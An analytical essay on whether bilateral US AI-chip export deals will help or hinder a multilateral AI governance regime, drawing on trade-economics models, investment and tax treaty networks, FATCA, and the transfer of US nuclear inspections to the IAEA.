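In the late 1980s and early 1990s, multilateral trade talks stalled while the United States and Europe pursued preferential deals. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked in 1991 whether such deals were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for general liberalisation. That year, Larry Summers argued that regional deals could just as easily speed up general liberalisation as slow it down.

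### Insiders and outsiders

Suppose a Gulf state gains 4 if nobody has a chip deal, 6 under general rules that give every state the same access, and 10 if it has access that its neighbour lacks. Before it signs a deal, it supports general rules, because they would raise its gain from 4 to 6. After it signs, it opposes them, because they would reduce its gain from 10 to 6. Its neighbour also starts with 4, but falls to 2 when investors move their data centres to the state with the chips. General rules would now raise the neighbour's gain by 4 instead of 2, so it wants them more.

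| Situation | Partner's gain | Outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No deals | 4 | 4 |
| Partner has exclusive access | 10 | 2 |
| General rules | 6 | 6 |

The effect on general rules then depends on how many states must consent to them. The partner can block them if every state has to agree, as is customary in the WTO, but not if a majority is enough, because its frustrated neighbours outnumber it.

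Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, explains how the partner's reversal could happen in a democracy. In Levy's model, a majority vote decides trade policy, so the outcome depends on the voter in the middle. If a bilateral deal benefits that voter so much that general free trade would leave them worse off, the country rejects general free trade. This is most likely when the two countries have similar amounts of labour and capital, because they can trade different varieties of the same goods with little effect on wages.

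Levy also concludes that bilateral deals can never increase political support for multilateral free trade. Voters accept a deal only if it makes them better off, so those who would have rejected general free trade before the deal have at least as much reason to reject it afterwards. That reasoning applies to signatories, which can refuse a deal that would harm them, but not to outsiders, which cannot refuse a deal between other countries.

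The partner has most to defend when its gains come at other countries' expense. Krishna (1998), in *Regionalism and Multilateralism*, models governments that respond to lobbying by concentrated interest groups. If two countries only open their markets to each other, one country's producers gain roughly what the other's lose, and the deal struggles to win political support. Trade diversion makes support easier to win because producers in both countries then gain at the expense of the rest of the world. Producers therefore lobby hardest for the deals that divert the most trade, and those deals also give them the most to lose from general free trade. Krishna finds that such a deal can make general liberalisation politically impossible where it had been possible before.

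Krishna's result depends on producers having more influence than the consumers who would benefit from cheaper imports. It also depends on diversion. In the chip example, part of the partner's gain of 10 comes from data centres that its neighbour would otherwise have had. If the deal attracted only new investment, the partner might gain 6 and have no privilege to protect.

In *A Domino Theory of Regionalism*, Baldwin (1993) describes how exporters in non-member countries lose profits when a bloc integrates more closely. These exporters lobby their governments harder to join, and some countries do. The remaining outsiders now face a disadvantage in more markets, so their exporters lobby harder too, and the bloc grows again. The hope that countries outside the chip deals will seek chips and accept the conditions rests on the same process.

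Baldwin's domino effect requires the bloc to admit newcomers, and its members may not want to. Lake (2016) considers a country that has one free trade agreement and could sign a second with an outsider. The second agreement would make the country a hub, with preferential access to both partners while they lacked such access to each other. But the two partners might later sign their own agreement, and the hub would then have to share its privileges. In Lake's model, a country signs the second agreement, a step towards global free trade, only if it gives the future little enough weight. A more patient government keeps its single agreement, and the expansion stops.

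This obstacle is smaller for chips. Washington has little to fear from later deals among its partners, because none of them can supply the others with new processors. The partners have no published right to keep anyone out. Each new deal also makes the earlier ones less exclusive. If Washington gave the outsider in the example the same access as the partner, both might end up with about 6, and the partner would no longer have reason to oppose general rules.

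Bilateral deals can also make a general agreement possible by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Saggi and Yildiz (2010), in *Bilateralism, multilateralism, and the quest for global free trade*, compare what happens when governments may sign both bilateral and multilateral agreements with what happens when they may sign only multilateral ones. If all countries are alike, global free trade results in both cases. If countries have different endowments, or if governments care more about producers than about consumers and tariff revenue, global free trade is sometimes stable only when bilateral deals are also possible. When governments can liberalise only for everyone at once, a reluctant country can stay out and still benefit from the others' tariff cuts. It has more reason to take part if the others can sign deals that exclude it.

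The result assumes that any two countries can make a deal with each other. But only the United States and other chip-producing countries can deny others access to chips. They would have to use that power to bring states into a common agreement, as Belfield proposes, but they could equally use it to sell access to one state at a time.

### What the hub would lose

The example assumes that the partner keeps everything it gains, but Washington charges for access. The partner would pay up to 6 for exclusive access, since paying 6 would leave it with 4, the same as having no deal. If it pays 3, it keeps 7 and opposes general rules, which would give it 6 without payment. If it pays 5, it keeps 5 and would prefer general rules. A higher price therefore makes the partner more favorable to general rules, but it gives Washington a reason to oppose them, because Washington would lose the 5 it collects.

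The timing of the payment also matters, because a partner that has already made investments it cannot recover will compare 10 with 6, whatever it paid.

The closest parallel in trade theory is *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* (Limão, 2006), which models a large country that grants lower tariffs in return for cooperation on matters such as labour standards, the environment or intellectual property. The country's bargaining power comes from the threat to withhold the preference. If it cuts its general tariff, a partner would lose less by losing the preference, so the country can demand less in return. This makes general tariff cuts less attractive to it than they would otherwise be.

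The same thing would happen to Washington. If general rules guaranteed every state a gain of 6, Washington could sell one state a privilege that raised that state's gain to 10. The buyer would pay at most 4 for it, because it would get 6 instead of 4 if it refused. In an earlier version of the paper, Limão traces the problem to the exceptions to the MFN rule, including Article XXIV, and finds that large and small countries may disagree about whether to tighten that rule.

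Karacaovali and Limão give an example from Europe. In 2000, the European Commission argued against cutting the EU's support price for sugar by about 25 percent. It said the cut would cost a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries €250 million, because some of them sold sugar to the EU on preferential terms. Those countries had reason to defend their preferential access, and the Commission could cite their losses to justify avoiding a reform it did not want either.

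### The evidence from tariffs

Nobody can observe what a country's general tariffs would have been without its PTAs. Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, addresses this problem by comparing US tariff cuts across products in the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations of 1986 to 1994. Some products had begun to enter the United States under preferences since the previous round, and others had not. Any change in the US government's general willingness to cut tariffs would have affected both groups.

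The United States cut its general tariffs less on products that received preferences than on other products. Limão estimates that the cuts would have been twice as large without its preferential trade agreements. The effect was about the same for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as for the preferences that the United States gives to developing countries.

Karacaovali and Limão used a similar method for the EU. In the same round, the EU cut its general tariffs by an average of 4.4 percentage points on products without preferences, but by only 2.9 points on products that at least one preferential partner could sell there duty-free. Part of that gap could have other causes, such as partners asking for preferences on products where they expected general tariffs to stay high. The economists therefore predicted which products would have preferences from facts that the later tariff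 cuts could not have influenced, such as whether the partner was already exporting the product in 1994 and how world prices had moved. They estimate that preferences kept the EU's general tariffs on the affected products about 1.4 points higher than they would otherwise have been, which is a large effect given that the average tariff on those products was 4.7 percent.

Two further results support this explanation. The economists found no slowdown for products whose preferential tariff was still above zero, which the EU could have cut further to preserve the partner's advantage. They also found none for countries that joined the EU, which could compensate new members directly with money. A general reluctance to open certain industries would not obviously produce either exception. But the method compares products with each other, so it can show what would have happened without any preferences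 only if those preferences did not affect tariffs on other products. It also cannot show whether PTAs made the round easier or harder to conclude.

Estevadeordal and colleagues found the opposite in Latin America. They followed ten countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001, using the general tariffs that governments actually charged. About 98 percent of these were well below the ceilings agreed at the WTO, so governments could raise or lower them. Countries in free trade areas later made larger cuts to their general tariffs in the industries they had opened to partners. If a country charging the sample's average general tariff of 15 percent gave one partner free access, it tended to cut that general tariff by more than three percentage points afterwards.

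They attribute this to the cost of trade diversion. When buyers switch to a more expensive supplier inside the bloc, they waste some of the country's money, and a lower general tariff brings the cheaper supplier back. They found no clear change in customs unions, whose members set external tariffs together. Each member has to consider that a lower tariff would reduce its partners' advantage. Together, the members also have more power over world prices, which they can use by keeping tariffs high.

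Estevadeordal and colleagues treat the contrast as evidence that preferences caused the cuts. They argue that if some industries had been easier to open to everyone, the same pattern should have appeared in both kinds of bloc. They also used the tariffs that a country's partners charged to predict its own preferences, and the result held. But the economist Pramila Crivelli later repeated the analysis with controls for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. In those years, Latin American governments were abandoning policies that protected home industry from imports, so they may have been lowering both kinds of tariff for the same reason.

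### Why the results differ

The American and European work concerns commitments that governments exchanged in a multilateral round, while the Latin American work concerns tariff cuts that each government could make alone. A government might refuse to give up a preference in a negotiation and still lower a tariff that was hurting its own consumers.

Tariffs in Latin America were also about twice as high as those in the United States and the EU, where they averaged roughly 7 and 8 percent before the Uruguay Round. A high tariff makes trade diversion more expensive, and it can be cut for everyone without eliminating the partner's advantage, whereas almost any general cut to a low tariff threatens that advantage. The results for other rich countries fit this explanation fairly well. Japan's average tariff was about 7 percent, and its preferences for developing countries seem to have kept its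 general tariffs 1.7 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been. Canada's average was about 12 percent, and its free trade with the United States seems to have lowered its general tariffs.

Estevadeordal and colleagues add a third explanation. Rich countries often grant preferences to win concessions outside trade, so they want to keep the preferences valuable, whereas Latin American countries mostly exchanged market access for market access. This probably explains only part of the difference, because US general tariffs also fell more slowly for products covered by NAFTA, which was much more of an exchange of market access than the preferences for developing countries were.

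Later reviews have not settled the matter. Bown and Tovar (2016) still describe the conflicting results as a puzzle and note that theory allows both outcomes. More recent evidence suggests that "deep" agreements, which cover regulation and other policies as well as tariffs, act as building blocks, since their members also tend to cut general tariffs. In *Is the WTO passé?*, Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2015) are sceptical of treating PTAs as a substitute for the WTO. They credit the WTO with policy outcomes very different from those the recent wave of PTAs would probably produce.

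General rules can also make later bilateral deals easier. Fugazza, of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, found that when the United States let its free trade partners sell products duty-free from the first day of an agreement, these were especially the products on which it had cut its general tariffs most in the Uruguay Round. A correlation between general rules and bilateral deals therefore does not show that the bilateral deals came first.

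### From tariffs to chips

The chip deals resemble the American and European preferences more than the Latin American ones, because general access to chips would reduce what Washington can ask for in return. The trade evidence therefore somewhat supports the view that the deals will make Washington less willing to accept general rules.

The process that may have opened Latin American markets has no close equivalent in AI chip deals. A country that favors some foreign suppliers over others bears the cost of trade diversion itself, because it pays more for imports. But the United States is selling chips, so if it licenses them to a state that offers a large investment instead of one that would make better use of them, the state left out bears most of the loss. Nvidia might lose some sales, but it can sell the chips elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply.

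That shortage is another difference, because a tariff cut for one country does not use up anything another country needs. Under general rules, the partner in the example might get less than 6 if it had to share a fixed supply with many newcomers, and it would then fight harder to keep its privileged access. As production grows, exclusive access should lose value, and partners should have less reason to defend it.

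A tariff preference is the gap between two rates, so any cut in the general rate shrinks it. Security clearance can be extended to new sites without reducing its value to existing holders. If a data centre in Jakarta passes the same inspection as one in Doha, the Doha site remains just as secure and just as entitled to its chips. Its owner loses only if the Jakarta site takes chips or customers away. But this holds only if any site that meets known conditions can get clearance. While Washington decides case by case under secret terms, clearance is a favour, and those who have it have reason to oppose extending it to others.

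Washington can also withdraw access to chips more easily than it can withdraw most trade concessions. Suppose that exclusive access is worth 10 to a partner while it lasts, and that general rules nobody could suspend at will are worth 6. Suppose also that a cut-off would leave the partner with nothing, because it has already removed its Chinese equipment. If the partner puts the chance of a cut-off at 40 percent, exclusive access is worth 6 on average, the same as the general rules. At any higher risk, it would prefer the general rules. If it also loses 2 whatever happens, it would prefer them at any risk above 20 percent. Partners of an unpredictable hub country may therefore come to support general rules, provided that those rules would restrain the hub.

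The hub's own interest probably depends less on how easily it can withdraw the concession. The United States can suspend its preferences for developing countries much more freely than it can leave NAFTA, yet Limão found similar effects for both.

Europe's experience with new members suggests that compensation could overcome a partner's opposition. In the example, the partner loses 4 under general rules and the outsider gains 4, so a single outsider would have to hand over its entire gain to compensate the partner. Three outsiders would gain 12 and could pay the partner 4 and keep 8. However, many of the states without chip deals are poor, and Washington would also need compensation for the payments it could no longer collect. It might accept better security or shared inspection costs instead of money.

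The trade models also deal only with removing restrictions. A multilateral AI regime might add restrictions, such as limits on training. A state could welcome equal access to chips but refuse any limit on how it uses them.

The closest equivalent to the tariff studies would be a study of how Washington treats states without a chip deal. If the deals are stumbling blocks, licence rules for those states should stay strict or become stricter, even where the security risk is no greater than in the Gulf. BIS imposed licence requirements on Singapore and four other states in November 2026, which fits that prediction. But the reason BIS gave was concern about leaks to China, which would have existed without any deal in the Gulf.

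## What became of bilateral networks in tariffs, investment and tax

The tariff studies measure how bilateral deals affect general rules, but not whether governments later combine the deals. Governments have built large bilateral networks in tariffs, investment and tax. The United States used its tariff agreements to help create the GATT. An attempt to write a general investment treaty failed. In tax, other governments turned a set of American bilateral agreements into a common system, which the United States did not join.

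### American tariff agreements and the GATT

Before the 1930s, American presidents negotiated many trade agreements that never took effect. One section of the Tariff Act of 1897 let the president offer tariff cuts of up to 20 percent if the Senate and Congress approved each agreement. The president negotiated agreements with seven countries, but the Senate ratified none of them, according to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Operation of the Trade Agreements Program* (1949).

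The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of June 1934 removed that obstacle. Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt three years to cut tariffs by up to half in return for cuts abroad. He could do so by executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, does not need the Senate's consent. Congress had renewed this authority four times by 1945. By the end of that year the United States had signed 31 agreements with 27 countries, including three each with Canada and Cuba. An agreement with Paraguay in 1946 brought the total to 32 agreements with 28 countries.

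All the agreements except those with Cuba were based on an unconditional MFN clause. Until 1923 the United States had usually offered a conditional version, which required the partner to make a concession of its own in return for each new benefit. The 1934 Act also required the president to extend tariff cuts to other countries generally, except in specified circumstances.

This arrangement encouraged countries to let others bargain and then enjoy the results. American officials therefore normally offered a cut on a product only to a country that supplied much of it. If most imported watches came from Switzerland, they would ask Switzerland for concessions in return for a lower tariff on watches. Smaller suppliers got the lower tariff too, but this gave away little. Because the partners had no exclusive access to lose, they lacked the motive for resisting general rules found in Levy's and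 Krishna's models.

By 1945 the United States was running out of tariff cuts to offer. It had already made the largest cut the law allowed on more than 40 percent of dutiable imports, and smaller cuts on more than 20 percent. Congress then let the president halve the rates in force on 1 January 1945, many of which earlier agreements had reduced.

Washington also wanted to end the preferential tariffs that Britain and its dominions, among them Canada and Australia, gave each other's goods, and it could not easily do this by negotiating with one country at a time. *The Genesis of the GATT Summary* (Mavroidis, 2013) describes the GATT as largely a bargain in which Britain sought general American tariff cuts and the United States sought an end to these preferences. The war had given Washington leverage. The 1945 agreement that gave Britain a $3.75 billion credit also committed Britain to support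 the American programme for freer multilateral trade.

From April to October 1947, the United States negotiated tariffs with 22 other countries in Geneva. The bargaining was still bilateral. Eleven American teams each negotiated product by product with one or more countries, while those countries also bargained with each other. The negotiators then combined the results in a single agreement, which entitled each signatory to all the others' tariff cuts in its own right. The U.S. Tariff Commission explained that the countries bargained at the same time mainly because each government's willingness to open its market depended on what the others did.

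Some of the GATT's most important text came from the earlier bilateral agreements. Its MFN clause and its article on tariff concessions closely resemble theirs. Its escape clause, which lets a government withdraw a concession that seriously injures domestic producers, follows one in the 1942 agreement with Mexico. Most of the other rules came from a draft charter for an International Trade Organization, which was never created. Unlike the bilateral agreements, the GATT also prohibited increases in the British and other preferences that it left in place.

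The 1934 Act, as amended, which authorised the bilateral programme, also allowed the president to join the GATT without going to the Senate. To join quickly, members accepted a weaker agreement. They applied the rules on general commercial policy only as far as their existing laws allowed, and could leave on 60 days' notice. The provisional arrangement still lasted almost 50 years.

The bilateral network contributed much less to the GATT's membership. Only eight of the 28 bilateral partners took part in Geneva. Sweden, Switzerland, Mexico and Argentina were among those absent. India, Australia and Norway took part even though they had never signed their own agreements under the 1934 Act. An AI agreement could likewise borrow the terms of the Gulf chip deals even if its founding members were a quite different group of states.

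The United States had by far the strongest economy of the countries negotiating in Geneva, but Mavroidis finds that it often accepted exceptions or weaker wording to keep others in the talks. Chile, for instance, won further exceptions to the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule. Developing countries had little influence on the tariff bargaining, however, because they were seldom the principal supplier of any product.

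### Investment treaties without an institution

In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. Most such treaties also let an investor take the host government to arbitration. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first in 1959. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, counted 2,843 at the end of 2024, along with 480 broader economic treaties that contain investment provisions. Governments signed at least 44 more of these agreements in 2025, bringing the combined total to 3,369, according to UNCTAD's *International investment agreements database update* (2026).

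West Germany, Britain, France, the United States and other capital-exporting countries each built their own network of investment treaties, mostly with developing countries, so no single state was the hub. Their treaties are still much alike. Schill (2008), in *Investment Treaties*, attributes this to the model texts these governments used, which were based on a 1967 draft convention by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The convention never became binding, but it was the source of the standard clauses in bilateral treaties. Optimists about the chip deals expect the reverse, that bilateral deals will lead to a multilateral regime.

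Developing countries signed bilateral investment treaties while opposing similar rules at the United Nations. In the 1960s and 1970s they used the General Assembly to attack the Hull Rule, named after US Secretary of State Cordell Hull, which required "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation for expropriated property. Yet the treaties they signed often gave investors more protection than the Hull Rule had. *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (Guzman 1998) explains this apparent contradiction by distinguishing what benefits one developing country from what benefits all of them together.

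Suppose an investor will build a mine in one of two similar countries. Without a treaty, neither country can make a binding promise, and whichever gets the mine can later take 8 units of the profits. Each has an even chance of getting it, so each expects to gain 4 on average. If one country signs a treaty that makes its promises enforceable and offers to take only 6, it attracts the mine and gains 6. The other then gets nothing unless it also signs and offers to take 5. They keep undercutting each other until the host country gains almost nothing. Each country has reason to sign regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither signed.

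Guzman's argument assumes that investors have few good alternatives outside the developing world, an assumption he thought reasonable but did not test. If an investor would have stayed at home without a treaty, the two countries together might gain from signing one. *The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* rejects the comparison with a one-off choice, because countries joined the system at different times from 1959 onwards and a single system can become more useful to each member as others join.

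States that bid for scarce chips with investment pledges are in a similar position to Guzman's developing countries. Qatar may be right to outbid a neighbour even if the two could have got the same chips for less by bargaining together. The number of states that have accepted Washington's terms is therefore weak evidence that they would vote for the same terms in a general agreement.

Schill argues that the investment treaties came to work much like a multilateral system, even without an institution. Under a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, an investor can claim better terms that the host country has promised to investors from elsewhere. In *Maffezini v. Spain*, a tribunal let an investor skip a waiting period because Spain's other treaties allowed quicker arbitration. Companies can also choose a treaty by setting up a subsidiary in a country that has signed it. In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine*,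 a majority of the tribunal agreed to hear a claim against Ukraine from a foreign-registered company owned by Ukrainians. Tribunals also make the law more uniform by relying on each other's decisions, although no rule obliges them to.

But no common court keeps these decisions consistent. After the Czech Republic took measures against a media company, a tribunal under the Czech-Dutch treaty ordered the country to pay the company's direct shareholder about $270 million. Another tribunal, under the Czech-US treaty, heard a claim by the shareholder's owner over the same measures and awarded nothing. Lawyers also dispute how much an MFN clause can import from other treaties. Critics say that tribunals have ignored differences in wording between the clauses. Schill's *MFN Clauses as Bilateral Commitments to Multilateralism* responds to this criticism.

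In 1995 the OECD's members began negotiating a general treaty, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which any country willing to accept its rules could have joined. The OECD's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1998) reported "significant progress" in April 1998, but the talks ended that December. According to Jackson's *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1999), the members asked for so many exceptions that some thought the draft worse than what they already had. EU governments wanted to keep favouring investors from other EU countries, France and Canada wanted to exempt culture, and the United States wanted to exempt subsidies and government purchasing. Canada and the EU also objected to the Helms-Burton Act, an American law that penalises foreign companies for using property confiscated by Cuba.

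Campaigners used the internet to organise against the treaty, partly because foreign companies could have used it to challenge state and local laws. They also complained that governments were negotiating in secret. In October 1998 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, withdrew France from the talks and proposed starting again at the World Trade Organization with developing countries included, as European Sources Online recorded. American negotiators had opposed such a move because it would reopen what OECD members had already settled.

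The standard clauses helped less than one might expect because rich countries had used them mainly in treaties with poorer ones. Guzman noted that, as of 1998, no two developed countries had signed a bilateral investment treaty with each other. The treaties formally gave poorer countries' investors the same rights, but those investors had little money in rich countries. A general treaty would have exposed rich governments to many more claims. The chip deals raise the same difficulty. Washington requires access controls and customer checks at data centres in Qatar, and a common rule would also apply to data centres in Texas.

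Without a general treaty, the network of investment agreements has been hard to update. Of the agreements signed between 2021 and 2025, 62 percent include protection for investors, compared with 98 percent of those signed up to 2010, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). But most of the 1,463 arbitration cases so far have been brought under older agreements, which governments can normally change only with the consent of each treaty partner.

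### Tax agreements that others combined

Governments had the same problem with tax. More than 3,000 bilateral treaties determine which of two countries may tax an item of income, and most follow a model that the OECD has revised repeatedly since 1963. By the 2010s, multinational companies were avoiding tax by routing profits through countries with favourable treaties, and renegotiating each treaty to close the gaps would have taken many years.

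The OECD's Multilateral Instrument, which nearly 70 jurisdictions signed in June 2017, changes many bilateral tax treaties at once. Each signatory lists the treaties it wants to amend, and a treaty changes only if both parties list it. Signatories must meet minimum standards on treaty abuse and dispute resolution, but they can reject most of the other changes. More than 100 jurisdictions have now joined. The United States has not, and American officials argued that its treaties already contained strong protection against abuse.

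An instrument like the one used for tax treaties could add the same security standard to every chip deal without changing the number of chips in each. But the tax instrument could succeed without the United States because most tax treaties are between other countries. The United States is a party to every chip deal, so it would have to consent to any instrument that amended them.

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 American law, is a closer precedent for the chip deals. It requires foreign banks to identify accounts held by Americans and report them to US tax authorities. A bank that refuses faces a 30 percent withholding tax on certain payments from the United States. Few international banks can do without access to American markets, but many could not comply without breaking privacy laws at home.

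Washington therefore negotiated a model agreement with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and published it in 2012. Under the usual version, banks report to their own government, which passes the information to the United States. More than 100 jurisdictions accepted this version or one in which banks report directly to Washington.

Two clauses made the model easier to generalise. One entitled a partner to any more favourable compliance terms that Washington gave another partner's banks. The other committed both governments to work with the OECD and the European Union on a common system for exchanging information.

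Once governments had changed their laws and banks had built systems to find American customers, both could use similar methods to find other countries' taxpayers. In 2013 the five European governments announced a pilot exchange among themselves, and the G20 backed a global standard. The OECD published its Common Reporting Standard in 2014, drawing heavily on the FATCA agreements. That October, 51 jurisdictions signed an agreement to exchange information under it. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now participate.

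The United States did not join. It already received the information it wanted under FATCA and gave less in return. Even its reciprocal agreements do not require it to report the balances of foreigners' accounts. The United States acknowledges in those agreements the need for equal exchange but has never provided it.

The other governments could go ahead because each had information that the others wanted. Germany, for example, could learn about its residents' accounts in Luxembourg without US help. States that buy chips could exchange information about suspicious customers in the same way.

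### What made merger possible

| Question | US tariff agreements | Investment treaties | FATCA agreements | Tax treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the hub? | United States | Several capital exporters | United States | No single state |
| Were clauses standard? | The main ones were | Largely, through model texts | Yes, through a published model | Largely, through the OECD model |
| Did benefits extend to others? | Yes, through MFN clauses and the 1934 Act | Yes, though lawyers dispute how far | Only easier compliance terms | Seldom |
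| What prompted a common instrument? | Few bilateral cuts left to offer, and post-war plans for trade | A wish for uniform rules, but the talks failed | Demand for the same data, with bank systems already built | Tax avoidance and slow renegotiation |
| Did the hub join? | Yes | There was nothing to join | No | The United States did not |

The common instruments in tariffs, investment and tax all grew out of public texts that many governments already used. The Gulf chip deals may also have a standard security text, but other governments cannot read it. They can read the technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea, though those agreements grant no chips.

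Clauses that extended one partner's benefits to the others kept partners from acquiring privileges they would later defend. No published chip deal has such a clause. Washington could hardly promise every partner as many chips as Qatar while supply is short, but it could copy the narrower clause in the FATCA model agreement and promise each partner any easier security condition it gave another. An exception for one partner would then weaken the rules for every partner, so Washington would have more reason to refuse it.

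Legal authority mattered in 1947 because Congress had already told the president to extend tariff cuts to trading partners generally and let him make them without a treaty. The Export Control Reform Act does not require equal terms for partners, but the Commerce Department could probably publish one standard for all of them under existing law. Giving an outside body a say over American licences would be a much larger step and might need new legislation.

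A common agreement also has to offer members something that separate deals do not. At Geneva, the United States could seek changes to a preferential system among several countries, and each participant benefited from the tariff cuts the others made for each other. The FATCA partners wanted each other's bank data. Chip buyers have less to offer each other than chip producers have to offer Washington, so a common agreement seems more likely to begin with the producers, unless it is only an agreement among buyers to exchange information.

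Finally, members must be willing to follow the rules themselves. The United States accepted this for tariffs, but it backed away from the investment treaty and reports less about bank accounts to its partners than they report to it. The published chip deals do not apply their security requirements to data centres in the United States.

An organisation that can host the drafting is useful too, as the OECD was for tax, but the OECD also hosted the failed investment talks. Pax Silica could host the drafting for chips if its members wanted it to. The FATCA precedent suggests that the partners might start with a shared system for checking customers, using the records that Washington already makes them keep. Such a system could have common rules, open membership and shared monitoring without limiting Washington's power to stop chip shipments.

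## How American nuclear inspections passed to the IAEA

Unlike the agreements on tariffs, investment or tax, American nuclear agreements required one government to send inspectors into another's facilities. From the mid-1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to one country after another, under separate agreements that gave American officials the right to check how the recipient used them. In the 1960s it began handing those inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This transfer is the closest precedent for what optimists hope will happen to the chip deals.

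### Reactors in exchange for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed a new international agency for nuclear energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Eighty-one states approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the agency for more than twenty years.

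The United States began making bilateral nuclear agreements before the IAEA opened. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed it to share civilian nuclear technology, and section 123 of the Act set the conditions for each "agreement for cooperation", which also had to go before Congress for a waiting period. By the end of 1959, the United States had such agreements with 42 countries, by the IAEA's count.

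The earliest agreements covered only research reactors and small amounts of uranium of little military use. Power reactors were more dangerous because they produce plutonium, which a country can separate from the used fuel (called reprocessing) and use in a bomb. From 1956, agreements that covered power reactors therefore gave American inspectors access at all times to any place or data they needed to account for the material. The United States could also review a facility's design, require records and approve the means of reprocessing, according to a US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paper in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings.

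The AEC, which ran the American nuclear programme, also carried out the inspections. Its inspectors first compared a country's reports with American shipping records. The AEC did not trust records alone, because a government that diverted material would presumably keep a false set. The US embassy usually gave about three weeks' notice of a visit. At the reactor, the inspectors counted the fuel elements, matched serial numbers where they could, and used a portable detector to confirm that selected elements contained enriched uranium. They also checked used fuel in storage pools for the blue glow it gives off, and took samples of powders and solutions back to American laboratories.

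### A clause that came before the agency

The IAEA's Statute allows it to apply safeguards to projects it has assisted, facilities a state volunteers, and items covered by a bilateral agreement if both parties ask it to. Eisenhower had expected the agency to supply nuclear material from its own stores, which would have made assisted projects the main thing it inspected. But in 1957 there was a glut of material and little demand for it. Fischer recalls in an article for the agency's bulletin that the IAEA then had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". To inspect much, it would need governments to hand over inspections they were already doing.

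From 1956, a year before the IAEA came into existence, American officials put a clause in their agreements with partner countries promising consultations on turning the inspections over to an international agency. The agreements also described American inspectors' rights in almost the same words that the IAEA's Statute later used for its own inspectors. After a transfer, IAEA inspectors could therefore see what the partner had already agreed to show American inspectors.

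### The Euratom exception

Washington made its largest exception before the IAEA had inspected anything. In 1958 it agreed to help Euratom, the nuclear community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, build nuclear power plants with a total capacity of 1,000 megawatts. Euratom would carry out its own inspections of the American equipment and fuel. It promised only to consult the IAEA and keep its inspection system "reasonably compatible" with the agency's.

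Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General and a former chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, protested by telegram to the chairman of the AEC and then to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American representative on the IAEA's Board of Governors, warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The AEC chairman agreed with Cole, arguing that other regions might form their own nuclear organisations to escape international inspection.

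The State Department and the president, who wanted to strengthen Western European institutions and bind West Germany to its neighbours, overruled them. Euratom also already had a working inspection system, while the IAEA had none. The decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. Fischer thinks its worst effect was on the Soviet Union, which would now have no view of West Germany's nuclear industry, the one it distrusted most. The Soviet Union had no reason to help build the IAEA's system and sided with the system's opponents.

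### Resistance in Vienna

India led those opponents. In June 1958 it proposed that the IAEA put off setting up a safeguards division, but lost the vote 17 to 6 despite Soviet support. Many developing countries saw inspection as an attempt by the great powers to limit their access to nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's book *Inspectors for Peace*. Their complaint was harder to answer because the nuclear powers, the Euratom countries and the Soviet Union's allies would all escape inspection by the agency they were helping to design.

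The Board approved the first general rules, INFCIRC/26, in January 1961. They covered only reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts, in practice mostly research reactors. American officials had concluded that the members would never accept a complete system at once, so they sought approval for one part at a time. Reactors that could produce more bomb material were inspected more often, up to six times a year, to catch any diversion of 200 grams between visits. The AEC later used the IAEA's criteria to schedule its own bilateral inspections.

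A companion document limited what inspectors could do. The host state had to approve each inspector, could send officials to accompany them, and normally received at least a week's notice. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the idea of letting foreigners into their most advanced laboratories and factories.

### The first transfer, in Japan

In September 1958, Japan became the first country to ask the IAEA to take over American inspections. The United States agreed in principle, once the agency was ready. The agency's first case also came from Japan. Canada supplied three tons of uranium for a Japanese research reactor for a token one dollar, and in January 1959 the Board approved special safeguards for the reactor. Canada and Japan had arranged the sale partly to break the deadlock in Vienna.

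In 1961 the United States, Canada and Japan proposed talks on replacing bilateral inspections with IAEA inspections. The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first agreement to make this change on 23 September 1963. *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), available in "The World and Japan" Database, kept the 1958 bilateral agreement in force but made the IAEA responsible for enforcing part of it.

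The United States and Japan jointly told the IAEA about each shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The agency added the items to an inventory, together with any plutonium that Japan produced with them, and sent both governments a copy every three months. While an item was on the inventory, the IAEA inspected it and the United States suspended, but did not give up, its own right to inspect it. The agreement ran for four years, and any party could leave on six months' notice, after which the suspension would end.

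The list covered two large reactors, one of them a demonstration power reactor, and eleven smaller reactors and test assemblies. The work was divided as follows:

| Task | Before the transfer | While an item was on the IAEA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying reactors and fuel | United States | United States |
| Inspecting them in Japan | AEC | IAEA |
| Receiving the detailed findings | US government | IAEA staff, and its Board where necessary |
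| Allowing Japan to send items to a third country | United States | United States, with notice to the IAEA |
| Responding to a breach | United States | IAEA Board, which could ask the United States to demand the items back |

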